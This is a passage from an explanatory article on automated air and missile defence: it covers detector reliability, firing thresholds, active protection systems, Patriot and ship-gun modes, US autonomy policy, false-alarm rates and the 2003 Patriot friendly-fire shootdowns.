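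*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* gives a milder real example. The team set the detector's threshold to allow 0.1 false alarms per frame on validation images. With the same threshold, the detector produced 0.11 per frame on the published test images and 0.18 on the held-out blocks.

Engineers can correct overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by a constant before converting them to percentages. Dividing by 2 would lower the clear drone's 94 per cent to 74 per cent. To find the right constant, they need labelled examples from the place where the system will be used. The correction never changes which class comes first, so it can lower the confidence of a wrong answer but not correct it. Other methods look for inputs that differ from the training data and refer them to a person, which works only if there is time for that person to respond.

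### Decoys and misleading inputs

A decoy can look like a weapon without having the weapon's capabilities. Russia has sent cheap imitation drones along with its Shaheds to draw fire and use up interceptors. A detector that labels such a drone "Shahed" may have recognised the shape correctly, but the image may not show whether the drone carries a warhead.

There are few public measurements of how well fielded detectors cope with decoys. The drones in INTERPOL's trial had not been modified to avoid detection, so the trial did not measure how well detectors find disguised ones. Detectors' accidental mistakes give some idea of how decoys might affect them. In the thermal study's building scenes, 11 per cent of detections were false, compared with 1 to 3 per cent against other backgrounds, partly because the network mistook aircraft for drones. It also falsely detected drones in text that the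 camera had printed on the picture. Many training videos contain such text, and the network may have learned to associate it with drones.

Patterns designed to deceive a particular network can have stronger effects. In laboratory tests, they have made networks overlook an object or report the wrong class, even when a person would not be confused. The effect often weakens at greater distances, from other viewing angles or against other networks, so laboratory results probably overstate the danger to a system whose details the attacker doesn't know.

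Developers can include known decoys in training and testing, and compare the image with evidence that is harder to copy, such as a radar echo or a flight path. Longer observation also helps when there is time. The bird-protection system predicted a species with more than 99 per cent accuracy after watching changes of posture for three to four seconds. Even then, a decoy that copies the real drone's shape, speed and heat may remain indistinguishable from it until it lands.

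### Combat footage, retraining and more sensors

Developers reply that they can train on the conditions their systems will meet, and the cross-dataset results support the principle. Ukrainian interceptor drones are the leading example. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, relaying a New York Times report, describes SkyFall's P1-Sun Long, designed to hunt Shahed drones. UNIAN reports that the AI systems train on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions and that Ukrainian companies also use imitation targets. Once an operator confirms the attack, the drone steers itself to the target. The makers claim these interceptors are already in combat.

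Footage from the front has an advantage over a public dataset because it shows the actual targets through similar cameras, with the haze, darkness and camera shake of real use. But 10,000 videos may represent far fewer distinct situations if many come from the same nights and places. The sample is also selective. An interception video exists because somebody found the target and pursued it, so the footage probably lacks Shaheds that nobody spotted and most of the birds and friendly aircraft that an interceptor must leave alone.

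The published claims do not include an accuracy figure. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that one company in Brave1, a government defence-technology programme, automated 95 per cent of the interception process, but a system could do that and still make many mistakes.

In a demonstration for journalists, SkyFall's system spotted its target, an imitation Shahed, long before the pilot did. This is an advantage if it happens regularly, but it was a single event that the maker arranged. The demonstration shows that the system can find something shaped like a Shahed, and also that an imitation can trigger it.

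The United States is evaluating similar software. Defense Daily's *Media Gaggle With Lt. Col. Alex Morse* reports that a military task force is working with soldiers and the maker, Perennial Autonomy, to improve autonomous targeting for the Bumblebee V2, a small quadcopter that intercepts drones. The report gives no recognition results.

If the enemy changes a drone's shape or colour, developers can also collect new footage and quickly retrain the network. *The bigger picture*, a British government case study, repeats a claim by Vizgard, a London company, that its software has cut the time to improve a model in the field from weeks to days. The case study gives no accuracy figures from before or after such an update.

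An update can also make a network worse at what it already does well. Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, trained one network on three thermal drone datasets in turn. The last was CST, in which nearly all the drones are small or tiny. After ordinary retraining on CST, the network had lost 90 per cent of its original accuracy on the first dataset. Its ability to detect large drones fell almost to zero within the first pass through the new data. Tests on the new footage alone would have missed this loss, because performance there improved.

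The loss is partly avoidable. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed 300 older images of drones of various sizes into the last stage of training, the loss fell to between a third and a half, depending on how they chose the images. They ran each version only once. At the previous stage, they had used the old network's outputs to guide the new one, and it kept 95 per cent of its original accuracy. The guidance may explain only part of this result, because the second dataset, used at that stage, was much more like the first, and they did not run the stage without guidance for comparison. A safe update requires retesting on the old conditions as well as the new ones, which slows retraining.

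The third part is combining sensors. According to Brewczyński and colleagues, daylight cameras mostly verify and follow drones that other sensors have already found. Vizgard's steerable cameras are used this way.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two results. Suppose a radar and a camera each miss 10 per cent of drones and wrongly flag 10 per cent of birds, and their errors are independent. If the system reports a drone only when both sensors detect one, it flags 1 per cent of birds but misses 19 per cent of drones. If it reports a drone when either sensor detects one, it misses 1 per cent of drones but flags 19 per cent of birds. In practice, the errors are rarely independent. Fog impairs both visible-light and thermal cameras, and a small, distant plastic drone is hard for both cameras and radar to detect.

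The Oslo results do not show that systems with more sensors recognise drones better. Systems averaged 253 points in the passive-sensor tests, which included radio receivers, and 249 in the multi-sensor tests. This is only weak evidence against combining sensors, because the tests took place on different days with different drones, and the scoring gave points for details such as the pilot's position, which radio receivers are well suited to provide.

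## How an intercept is authorised

After a system recognises an object, it must still determine whether it is authorised to fire. It can do this in microseconds only by checking its measurements against a rule that people approved earlier. Engineers, lawyers and commanders may have spent years choosing the rule's limits on speed, distance and direction. A chip that makes one comparison every 10 nanoseconds can check fifty such limits in half a microsecond.

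### When firing is the better choice

A firing rule has to weigh the cost of shooting at something harmless against the cost of letting a real threat through. Let p be the probability that the object is a threat, L_false the cost of a false engagement and L_miss the cost of a miss. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × L_miss, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L_false. Firing costs less when

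p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

The probability of a threat at which the system should fire depends only on how bad it is to fire at something harmless compared with failing to fire at a real threat. If both mistakes are equally bad, the system should fire when the probability is above 50 per cent. The cases in the table are invented, and the harm from each mistake is the average number of people it kills or seriously hurts.

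| Case | False engagement | Miss | Fire if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket metres from a crewed vehicle, nobody else close by | 0.01 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Same rocket, soldiers standing beside the vehicle | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| Unidentified aircraft, either hostile or a friendly two-seat jet | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Unidentified aircraft, either hostile or an airliner with 150 people | 150 | 10 | 94% |

The figure of 0.01 in the top row has some basis in practice. *Hardkill APS overview* (2017), a survey on the specialist blog Below the Turret Ring, reports that the Israeli army and the company Rafael put the chance that their Trophy system injures a soldier on foot at less than 1 per cent. At 0.01, firing makes sense even if only one in 200 such objects is a rocket. Having soldiers beside the vehicle raises that threshold fortyfold for the same rocket.

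For the friendly jet, the rule gives a threshold of 17 per cent, which few commanders would accept, because five out of six aircraft that just met it would be friendly. Counting only lives leaves out the lost aircraft, the damage to an alliance and the effect on pilots who have to fly past their own side's missiles. A commander who weighs the loss of the jet ten times as heavily gets a threshold of 67 per cent. Somebody has to choose how heavily to weigh each loss, since no sensor can measure that.

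The basic rule also assumes that every shot works and causes no loss of its own. If a shot stops a real threat with probability s and firing it causes a loss of c, the threshold becomes (L_false + c) / (L_false + s × L_miss). With s = 0.8 and no loss from firing, the threshold for the rocket in the top row rises only from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. The loss from firing can matter much more, because a vehicle that has fired its countermeasure may have a gap in its defence until the crew reloads. If that gap counts as a loss of 0.1 casualties, the threshold rises further, to 6.8 per cent.

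Both versions compare firing now with never firing, but a system with enough time can also wait and collect more evidence. A rocket fired from 10 m leaves no time for this. Against a drone 20 seconds away, a few more seconds of tracking or a radio call to a neighbouring unit may move p so close to 0 or 100 per cent that the exact threshold hardly matters.

### A narrow judgement

The developers of an active protection system can set limits on a few measurements so that nearly every object within those limits is a threat. While a rocket is in the air, the system then only has to check whether the object's measurements are within the limits. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it also calculates p during that time.

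Drozd, a Soviet design from the late 1970s and the first such system to enter service, responded only to objects moving at 70 to 700 m/s. This range excluded birds, vehicles and thrown stones, which are slower, as well as many rifle bullets and most tank rounds, which are faster. Two radars on the tank detected objects from about 250 m away. If an object's speed was within the range, Drozd fired a rocket that burst about 7 m from the tank and threw out about a thousand fragments.

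The speed check needs very little computing. A radar echo shifts in frequency by 2vf/c, where v is the object's closing speed, f the radar's frequency and c the speed of light. Drozd's radars worked at 24.5 GHz, so its speed limits correspond to shifts of about 11 and 114 kHz. A simple electronic filter can isolate the band between them. Drozd made all its calculations on an analogue computer.

The upper speed limit may also reflect how slow the rest of the system was. Below the Turret Ring puts Drozd's reaction time at about 350 ms. An object at 700 m/s takes 347 ms to fly from 250 m away to 7 m, where the rocket burst, so anything faster would have reached that point before Drozd could respond.

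A system cannot always identify a threat by speed alone. A bullet from a common assault rifle leaves the barrel at a little over 700 m/s and soon slows into Drozd's speed range, so the system also needs another clue, such as the strength of the echo. New Atlas describes a Swedish test in which Rheinmetall's Active Defence System (ADS), the predecessor of StrikeShield, stopped two rocket-propelled grenades and detected a 7.62 mm bullet but did not treat it as a threat. Systems can also check the direction of flight. According to Dean, Trophy does not fire if its tracking shows that a missile will miss the vehicle, which saves its few countermeasures for missiles that will hit.

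These checks determine whether something is about to hit the vehicle, which is nearly all that has to be decided for a rocket. They became less suitable when small drones began attacking armour. A drone at 50 m/s would have been too slow for Drozd. In June 2026, Rheinmetall and the Spanish company Indra agreed to add a new radar to StrikeShield. Defence Industry Europe's *Indra and Rheinmetall agree to integrate NEMUS AESA radar into StrikeShield* reports Indra's claim that the radar tracks objects from 10 m/s to more than 2,000 m/s.

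Widening the range of speeds that can trigger an intercept would cover slow threats such as drones, but it makes threats harder to tell from harmless objects, because birds, cars and footballs also move at 10 m/s. To fire at slow objects safely, the system has to recognise what they are, and recognition can be wrong. A rule that is safe for intercepting rockets may therefore be unsafe for intercepting drones from the same vehicle.

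### How StrikeShield waits until the last moment

StrikeShield is a distributed system, with many small sensors and explosive countermeasures fixed around the vehicle so that nothing has to turn towards the threat. A typical set for the Lynx infantry fighting vehicle has up to 15 radars, 35 electro-optical sensors and 33 countermeasures.

According to Below the Turret Ring, the radar in ADS covers distances from 35 to 10 m from the vehicle, and the optical sensors cover the last 2 m, though other accounts give 4 m. The optical sensors pass the object's exact position to the nearest countermeasure, which destroys the object with a directed blast about 1 m from the vehicle.

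A rocket at 300 m/s takes 110 ms to fly from 35 m to 2 m away, and another 3.3 ms to cover the last metre before the blast. Waiting until the rocket is 2 m away makes the decision easier, because a small error in direction matters less than at 35 m and the system can be almost certain whether the rocket will hit.

Intercepting a rocket close to the vehicle also reduces the harm a mistaken intercept can do. The blast stays near the vehicle, and Rheinmetall's *StrikeShield* brochure shows a trial in which the only damage to test dummies a few metres away was marked clothing. A late, contained blast therefore raises p, the estimated probability that the object is a threat, for real rockets and lowers the threshold they have to pass. However, the vehicle needs enough armour to absorb the debris, and a sensor fault in the last few metres leaves no time for a second attempt.

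### What the 560 microseconds cover

The manufacturer of ADS claims a reaction time of about 560 microseconds, but nobody seems to have published who measured it, with what instruments or against which projectile. *Active Protection Suites (for AFV)* (2009), a post on the blog Defense and Freedom, summarises a comparison of active protection systems by Dieter Haug, a German defence procurement official. It notes that ADS was the only one of them with "claimed" microsecond performance.

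Accounts of ADS also differ on when reaction time starts. A company announcement on PresseBox measures it from the moment the sensors have detected the projectile until a countermeasure goes off. Below the Turret Ring defines it as everything from detection through tracking to destruction, and gives a figure of 0.56 ms.

If the distances are right, that definition can't fit this figure. A rocket at 300 m/s takes 30 ms to fly from the radar's minimum range of 10 m to the blast 1 m from the vehicle. If the figure covers only the last stage, the timing most likely starts when the optical sensors detect the object. A tank round at 1,750 m/s travels 98 cm in 0.56 ms, almost exactly the metre between the start of optical tracking and the blast.

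Even then, it is unclear when the 0.56 ms ends. A reader of the blog objected that the blast needs time to reach the projectile: 0.5 ms to cover a metre, at an assumed speed of 2,000 m/s. If the 0.56 ms includes that time, the electronics have only 0.06 ms to measure and decide. If it doesn't, a tank round would already be past the blast point. The blog's author replied that the system starts to respond earlier than the reader supposed, and cited a former German procurement official who said that it had stopped such rounds in tests. The uncertainty hardly matters for a rocket, which is much slower.

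The minimum defeat distance is more useful to a crew. This is the shortest distance from which somebody can fire a projectile and still have the system stop it. Rheinmetall's *Reliable hard-kill protection with a minimal radar signature* (2018), a press release, puts it at less than 10 m, and the later brochure at about 10 m. Below the Turret Ring gives the relation

minimum defeat distance = interception distance + reaction time × projectile speed

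The maker's distance of 10 m implies a reaction time of 30 ms for a rocket travelling at 300 m/s and intercepted at a distance of 1 m, more than fifty times the advertised 0.56 ms. The 10 m may include a safety margin, which would make the true time shorter, but 30 ms is a better estimate of the time from launch to blast than the advertised figure.

A live-fire demonstration reported by New Atlas shows that ADS is quick enough for a close ambush, but not that it reacts in under a millisecond. A rocket-propelled grenade was launched 18 m from a Fuchs armoured carrier moving at 20 km/h, and ADS destroyed the grenade beside the vehicle. The grenade leaves the launcher at 110 m/s, so it takes about 164 ms to fly 18 m, or less if its motor ignites on the way. New Atlas puts the time available at a tenth of a second. A system that needed 50 ms to react would also have succeeded.

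The version in that demonstration used passive infrared sensors and a laser rangefinder, and New Atlas gives its reaction time as roughly 500 microseconds. The newer versions rely on radar for early warning, but their reported reaction time is nearly the same. The figure may measure a final trigger that the old and new versions share, or writers may have carried it over from the older product.

### Systems that have to aim

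Many active protection systems, including the Israeli Trophy and Iron Fist, fire an interceptor from a launcher that first has to turn. The German AWiSS launcher could turn at more than 600 degrees per second, which is fast for a heavy weapon, but a quarter turn still took up to 150 ms. Below the Turret Ring collects the following estimates, mostly from German sources.

| System | Type | Estimated reaction time | Distance of interception |
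|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | Distributed | 0.56 ms | 1 m |
| Drozd | Fixed launchers | 350 ms | 7 m |
| Trophy | Turning launcher | 300–350 ms | 10–30 m |
| AWiSS | Turning launcher | 355 ms | 10–25 m |
| KAPS (South Korea) | Launcher | 200–300 ms | Not given |
| Quick Kill (United States) | Vertical launcher | 350–400 ms | Not given |

The 0.56 ms for ADS probably covers only its last step, while the other times seem to include tracking and aiming, so the real gap is much smaller than the column shows. The 30 ms estimate makes ADS about ten times as fast as Trophy, compared with six hundred times using the 0.56 ms figure. The minimum defeat distances support this. For AWiSS, interception at 10 m and a reaction time of 355 ms give a minimum defeat distance of 117 m against a rocket at 300 m/s. Rheinmetall claims that its own distance of under 10 m is five to fifteen times shorter than that of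 launcher-based systems, which would make theirs up to 150 m.

Rheinmetall has an interest in that comparison, and other things matter besides a short distance. A launcher destroys the threat further away, so the vehicle needs less armour to absorb what is left. But the fragments are more dangerous to people nearby, and the Israeli army changed how its infantry moves around vehicles with Trophy. Dean reports that Trophy was proven in combat in 2011 and has since run for more than a million hours. Its slower reaction is a serious limit in a narrow street but much less so in open country.

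Reloading can take longer than reacting to a threat, so a false engagement could leave the vehicle open to a real attack just afterwards. Below the Turret Ring timed the automatic reload in a Rafael video at more than 1.5 seconds, during which a second rocket aimed at the same side would travel about 450 m.

Crews authorise every shot in advance by switching such a system on. Shephard Media's *Western demand for active protection systems intensifies* reports that American and European forces adopted these systems slowly because they worried about the safety of a weapon that fires by itself. They have since changed their minds because anti-tank missiles have become more numerous and more powerful. In terms of the firing rule, a miss became more likely and more harmful, while better safety engineering reduced the expected harm from an accidental shot.

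### Where a person has time to decide

Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, can fire with or without a person's approval of each shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on Hawley's 35 years of work with the system as an army psychologist, describes both modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

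The modes differ most when the operator does not act. If the operator is distracted, confused or cut off, a semi-automatic Patriot lets a threat through, while an automatic one may shoot down a friendly aircraft. The firing rule suggests choosing the mode whose failure does less harm. That usually means automatic fire against a ballistic missile, because few harmless objects resemble one and it may kill many people. For an unidentified aircraft, it means waiting for the operator's approval.

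Hawley describes roughly this division in Patriot's early years. Engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on a certain path was a warhead. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, and its crews were at first instructed not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with ballistic missiles were too complex and too short for a person to approve each step.

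If radar detects an aircraft 60 km away flying at 250 m/s, the aircraft takes about four minutes to arrive, which is long enough to ask another headquarters who it belongs to. A ballistic missile at 1,500 m/s covers the same distance in about 40 seconds, and the interceptor needs part of that time for its flight.

After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, the US Air Force barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied. A higher-level controller has a wider view of the air traffic, but Hawley points out that there is often no time to consult one during a ballistic missile attack. Requiring approval can therefore prevent a unit from firing at all.

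Guns that protect ships at close range face similar time limits. The American Phalanx has its own radars and a rapid-firing 20 mm gun. A missile flying at 300 m/s crosses the last 2 km in 6.7 seconds, and one at 700 m/s does so in 2.9 seconds. Phalanx can wait for an operator to press the firing button, or it can automatically engage any object that meets its speed and course limits unless the operator orders it to hold fire. With three seconds left, the operator can stop only a mistake that is already obvious. The captain makes the more useful decision earlier, choosing the mode after considering what other ships and aircraft are nearby.

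Interceptor drones leave more time for a person to authorise the intercept. The Ukrainian interceptors described earlier steer themselves to the target only after an operator has judged that it is an enemy drone and confirmed the attack. This division of work is sensible because the interceptor needs corrections many times a second during the final approach, while the answer to whose aircraft it is chasing rarely changes in that time.

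The Dutch company Intelic tested a longer chain in late September 2026. According to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying a Reuters report, the test had these steps:

1. A radar detected a drone that played the part of the enemy.
2. Intelic's Nexus software combined data from several companies' radars, sensors and cameras and judged the object to be hostile.
3. A reconnaissance drone checked this with image recognition.
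4. A person decided to launch the interceptor.
5. The interceptor, which AI also guided, reached the target.

Intelic's founder, Maurits Korthals Altes, said that the whole process could run without a person, but the test gives little evidence on whether it should. The organisers knew that the target was the "enemy", and the published account mentions no friendly drones that the software had to leave alone. The test therefore shows that the components can work together, but not how often the software would misclassify a friendly drone as hostile.

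Intelic's strongest argument for automation is that communication between people is slow. Anika Kempter, one of its engineers, said that in Ukraine it can take several minutes to pass messages between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. In three minutes, a drone at 50 m/s flies 9 km. If software immediately sent the track and pictures to one person, who decided in five seconds, the drone would fly only 250 m in that time. Automating the messages would therefore achieve most of the gain while leaving the decision to a person.

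The table compares the systems. The times for rockets, ships and Patriot are calculated from the speeds and distances above, and the times for drones are based on an assumed detection range of 1 to 5 km.

| System | Sensors | Time available | Who authorises | What a person can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS/StrikeShield | Radar, then optical sensors | 33 to 117 ms for a rocket from 10 to 35 m | Crew, by switching it on | Nothing once a close rocket is in the air |
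| Drozd | Radar | 0.35 to 3.5 s from detection | Crew, by switching it on | Almost nothing at the fast end |
| Ship close-in gun | Radar, sometimes a camera | About 3 to 7 s | Crew, by choosing automatic mode or firing by hand | The start of firing, or the rest of a burst |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Radar and coded radio replies | Minutes for an aircraft | Operator, for each engagement | The launch, and the missile in flight |
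| Patriot, automatic | Same | About 40 s for a ballistic missile | Crew, by choosing the mode | The launch if they act in time, and the missile in flight |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | Camera, after other sensors | 20 to 100 s for a drone at 50 m/s | Operator, by confirming the target | The attack, before confirmation |
| Intelic test | Radars, cameras and a reconnaissance drone | Similar, but only seconds for some jet drones | Person, by ordering the launch | The launch |

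The right-hand column can make human control look stronger than it is. An operator who can stop a missile in flight must first notice that something is wrong, and the display may show only the system's own mistaken track. Hawley writes that the American requirement for "positive human control" had never been clearly defined, and that developers treated it as met if somebody sat at the console. He also describes Patriot's automatic mode as nearly all or nothing, with few points where operators could influence the system's logic without stopping it.

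### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons. It was first issued in 2012, and the latest known version dates from January 2023. Its central requirement, listed in a department summary, is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also be shown to work reliably in realistic conditions, and the people who authorise their use must act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

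The word "appropriate" leaves a great deal open to interpretation. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and an official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. Its main check is a review by senior officials, which most new autonomous weapons must pass before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they defend a crewed vehicle, ship or base against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The exemption closely fits active protection systems and ship guns, but it would be much harder to apply to an interceptor drone that hunted over a wide area without a person's approval.

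On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Its aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public, so it is unclear which safeguards will remain. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for keeping the directive and tightening its terms, because people routinely confuse categories such as "semi-autonomous", where a person has chosen the target, and "operator-supervised", where the weapon chooses it and a person can intervene.

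Congress is moving to put the existing standard into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require appropriate human judgement and weapons that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Kelly (2026) proposed a separate bill with the same aim, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. A law would be harder to relax than a directive, which the department can rewrite itself. But if the law keeps the word "appropriate" without defining it, the argument over automatic fire will continue.

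International rules are less advanced. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group that leads the talks works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The group is due to report to a conference of the treaty's members in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding agreement by the end of that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

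A treaty on autonomous weapons would not necessarily rule out automatic defence. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limiting the targets, area and duration of use for all others. A system that fires only at rockets within a few metres of its own vehicle would probably meet those limits, but one that judged whether a distant aircraft was hostile would need far more restrictions.

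### The argument over automatic fire

Supporters of automatic fire base their case on speed and numbers. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the doctrine now states that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, adds that the document predicts a shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor. Korthals Altes makes a similar argument about jet-powered drones, which can leave a soldier a few seconds to decide.

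The need for speed clearly justifies automatic fire against a rocket fired across a street, because a person could not authorise the intercept in time. For drones, the case depends on how early they are detected. A jet drone at 140 m/s takes 36 seconds to cover 5 km but only 7 seconds to cover 1 km, so earlier warning may give a person enough time to authorise the intercept.

Authorisation is harder when many drones arrive at once. If 30 drones arrive within a minute and an operator needs 10 seconds for each, the operator can approve only six intercepts in that time. More operators would help, as would letting one person approve a whole group. Approving a group takes as little time as approving a single drone, but it relies on accurate tracking. If a friendly drone flies through the formation and the tracker swaps its identity with that of a hostile one, the approval transfers to the friendly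 drone.

One argument for human approval is that an operator may have information that the sensors do not provide, such as that a friendly patrol is due back, a nearby unit has lost its radio or the airport has just reopened. Hawley calls automatic rules "brittle" because they handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and he would leave those situations to people with the time and skill to judge them. He accepts automatic fire against ballistic missiles because they leave too little time for anything else.

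A separate argument for human decisions is that they leave a person who can explain the choice and answer for it, even though they do not guarantee a better result. Gallego (2026), in a letter to the defence secretary, warned of risks to American and allied forces if faster fielding reduces testing or human judgement. Ramos (2026), a former member of a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, also argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, though he concedes in the title that people also fire at the wrong targets.

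Supporters of automation can reply that the people who approved the rule and switched the system on are still responsible when it fires automatically. This is convincing when those people could foresee what the system would fire at. The crew of a vehicle with StrikeShield knows that it will attack fast objects about to hit the vehicle. A commander who switches on software that classifies every aircraft over a city can't foresee its decisions nearly as well, so accepting responsibility for them would mean much less.

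The Pentagon publicly avoids choosing between these views. An official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Yet by January 2021, according to Dean, the US Army had received enough Trophy systems for 400 Abrams tanks, and Trophy fires without a human approving each shot. The official's statement can be true only if switching Trophy on counts as being in the loop, if its shots are not critical decisions, or if a weapon that follows radar limits does not count as AI.

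## How fully automated firing goes wrong

When nobody approves each shot, any decision the software makes can lead to a shot, so a faster system has more chances to make a mistake. A system that makes 1,000 decisions per second makes 86.4 million a day. If one in a million is a false alarm, the system produces about 86 a day, or one every 17 minutes. To average one a year, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in 32 billion.

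### The cost of confirmation

One remedy is to fire only after several results in a row agree. At 1,000 results per second, ten take about 10 ms, in which a rocket at 300 m/s flies 3 m. If each result had a one-in-a-million chance of being false and errors were independent, the chance of ten false results in a row would be one in 10⁶⁰, which would practically eliminate false firings.

A detector's consecutive errors are far from independent. A glint or a bird that fools it is almost always still there a millisecond later. If the software checks once per millisecond but the camera records 60 frames per second, it uses each frame 16 or 17 times, so ten agreeing results can all come from one picture.

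The table keeps the overall rate at 86 false results a day and changes only how they cluster.

| Chance that the next result is also false | Separate episodes per day | Share that last ten results | False confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43 | 0.2% | One every 12 days |
| 90% | 8.6 | 39% | 3.3 a day |
| 99% | 0.86 | 91% | 0.8 a day |

In the bottom row, an average episode lasts 100 ms, so waiting 10 ms removes only 9 per cent of episodes. Reducing false confirmations to one a year would take about 570 agreeing results, or 570 ms. There is time for that when a drone is 20 seconds away, but a rocket fired from across a street arrives in 117 ms.

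Confirmation also delays the response to real threats. If a detector finds a rocket in 95 per cent of its results, independently each time, it needs 13 ms on average to get ten detections in a row. If it finds the rocket in only 70 per cent, it needs 115 ms on average, which is 2 ms before the rocket hits. Accepting eight detections out of ten would be quicker but would let more false alarms through. A different kind of evidence, such as a radar echo or a change in the object's course, usually helps more than another look at the same scene.

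### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(threat | alarm) = b h / (b h + (1 − b) f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of observed objects that are real threats), h is the share of threats that set off an alarm, and f is the share of harmless objects that do.

For realistic numbers, the table draws on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot engaged ballistic missiles nine times in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The table treats each flight as one harmless object and assumes that the system detects 99 per cent of missiles.

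| Friendly flights that set off an alarm | False alarms | Real alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 8.9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 68% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 8.9 | 96% |

If a system misjudged only one friendly flight in a thousand, more than four in five of its alarms would still be false. An alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if the system misjudges fewer than about one friendly flight in 4,600. Detecting every missile instead of 99 per cent of them would hardly change the figures in the table, because the false alarms come from the other 41,000 objects.

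The base rate depends on the area the system monitors and what is happening there. It is high for an active protection system that reacts only to objects moving as fast as a rocket, and would be high for Patriot during a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, it was low because Patriot was monitoring airspace with many friendly aircraft.

### Two friendly aircraft shot down

American Patriot units fired at two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units, so 18 per cent were false. Only about one in 20,000 of all flights was wrongly engaged. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine incoming missiles caused damage or loss of life. It also pointed out that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times,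 enough for even very rare failures to kill someone.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The battery sent a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew, not the software, then decided to fire in self-defence.

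US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had about one minute to decide according to the British report, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement.

The Ministry of Defence found that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. Ten checks within 10 ms would not have had that effect, because a jet flying at 250 m/s moves only 2.5 m in that time and its path looks unchanged.

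After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They put the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April, the software reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. According to Hawley, the director either did not know or had forgotten that the software would then fire by itself. The first available launcher fired, and its missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

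In this case, the software both classified the target and started the engagement. The director removed the last barrier to firing without meaning to order a shot. The safeguard introduced after the Tornado incident worked only if everyone remembered how the standby setting and the automatic mode interacted.

Accounts differ on what the software had detected. Hawley wrote in 2017 that interference had created a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor's seeker then found the jet. CNA, a research organisation that analyses US military operations, reported in 2018 that the software classified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. Hawley's 2007 report and the Defense Science Board also describe a misclassified aircraft. Both kinds of error occurred during the war. A television reporter quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database described tracks of missiles that did not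 exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles.

Investigators put much of the blame on people, including operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database. CNA reports that the operator had not examined the track before giving the order. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could still have stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do.

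### What caused the shootdowns

The rule for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world. The Ministry of Defence concluded that it should have been narrower and based on the threat Iraq was known to pose. A narrower rule would have been safer for the Tornado, but it might have missed a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had.

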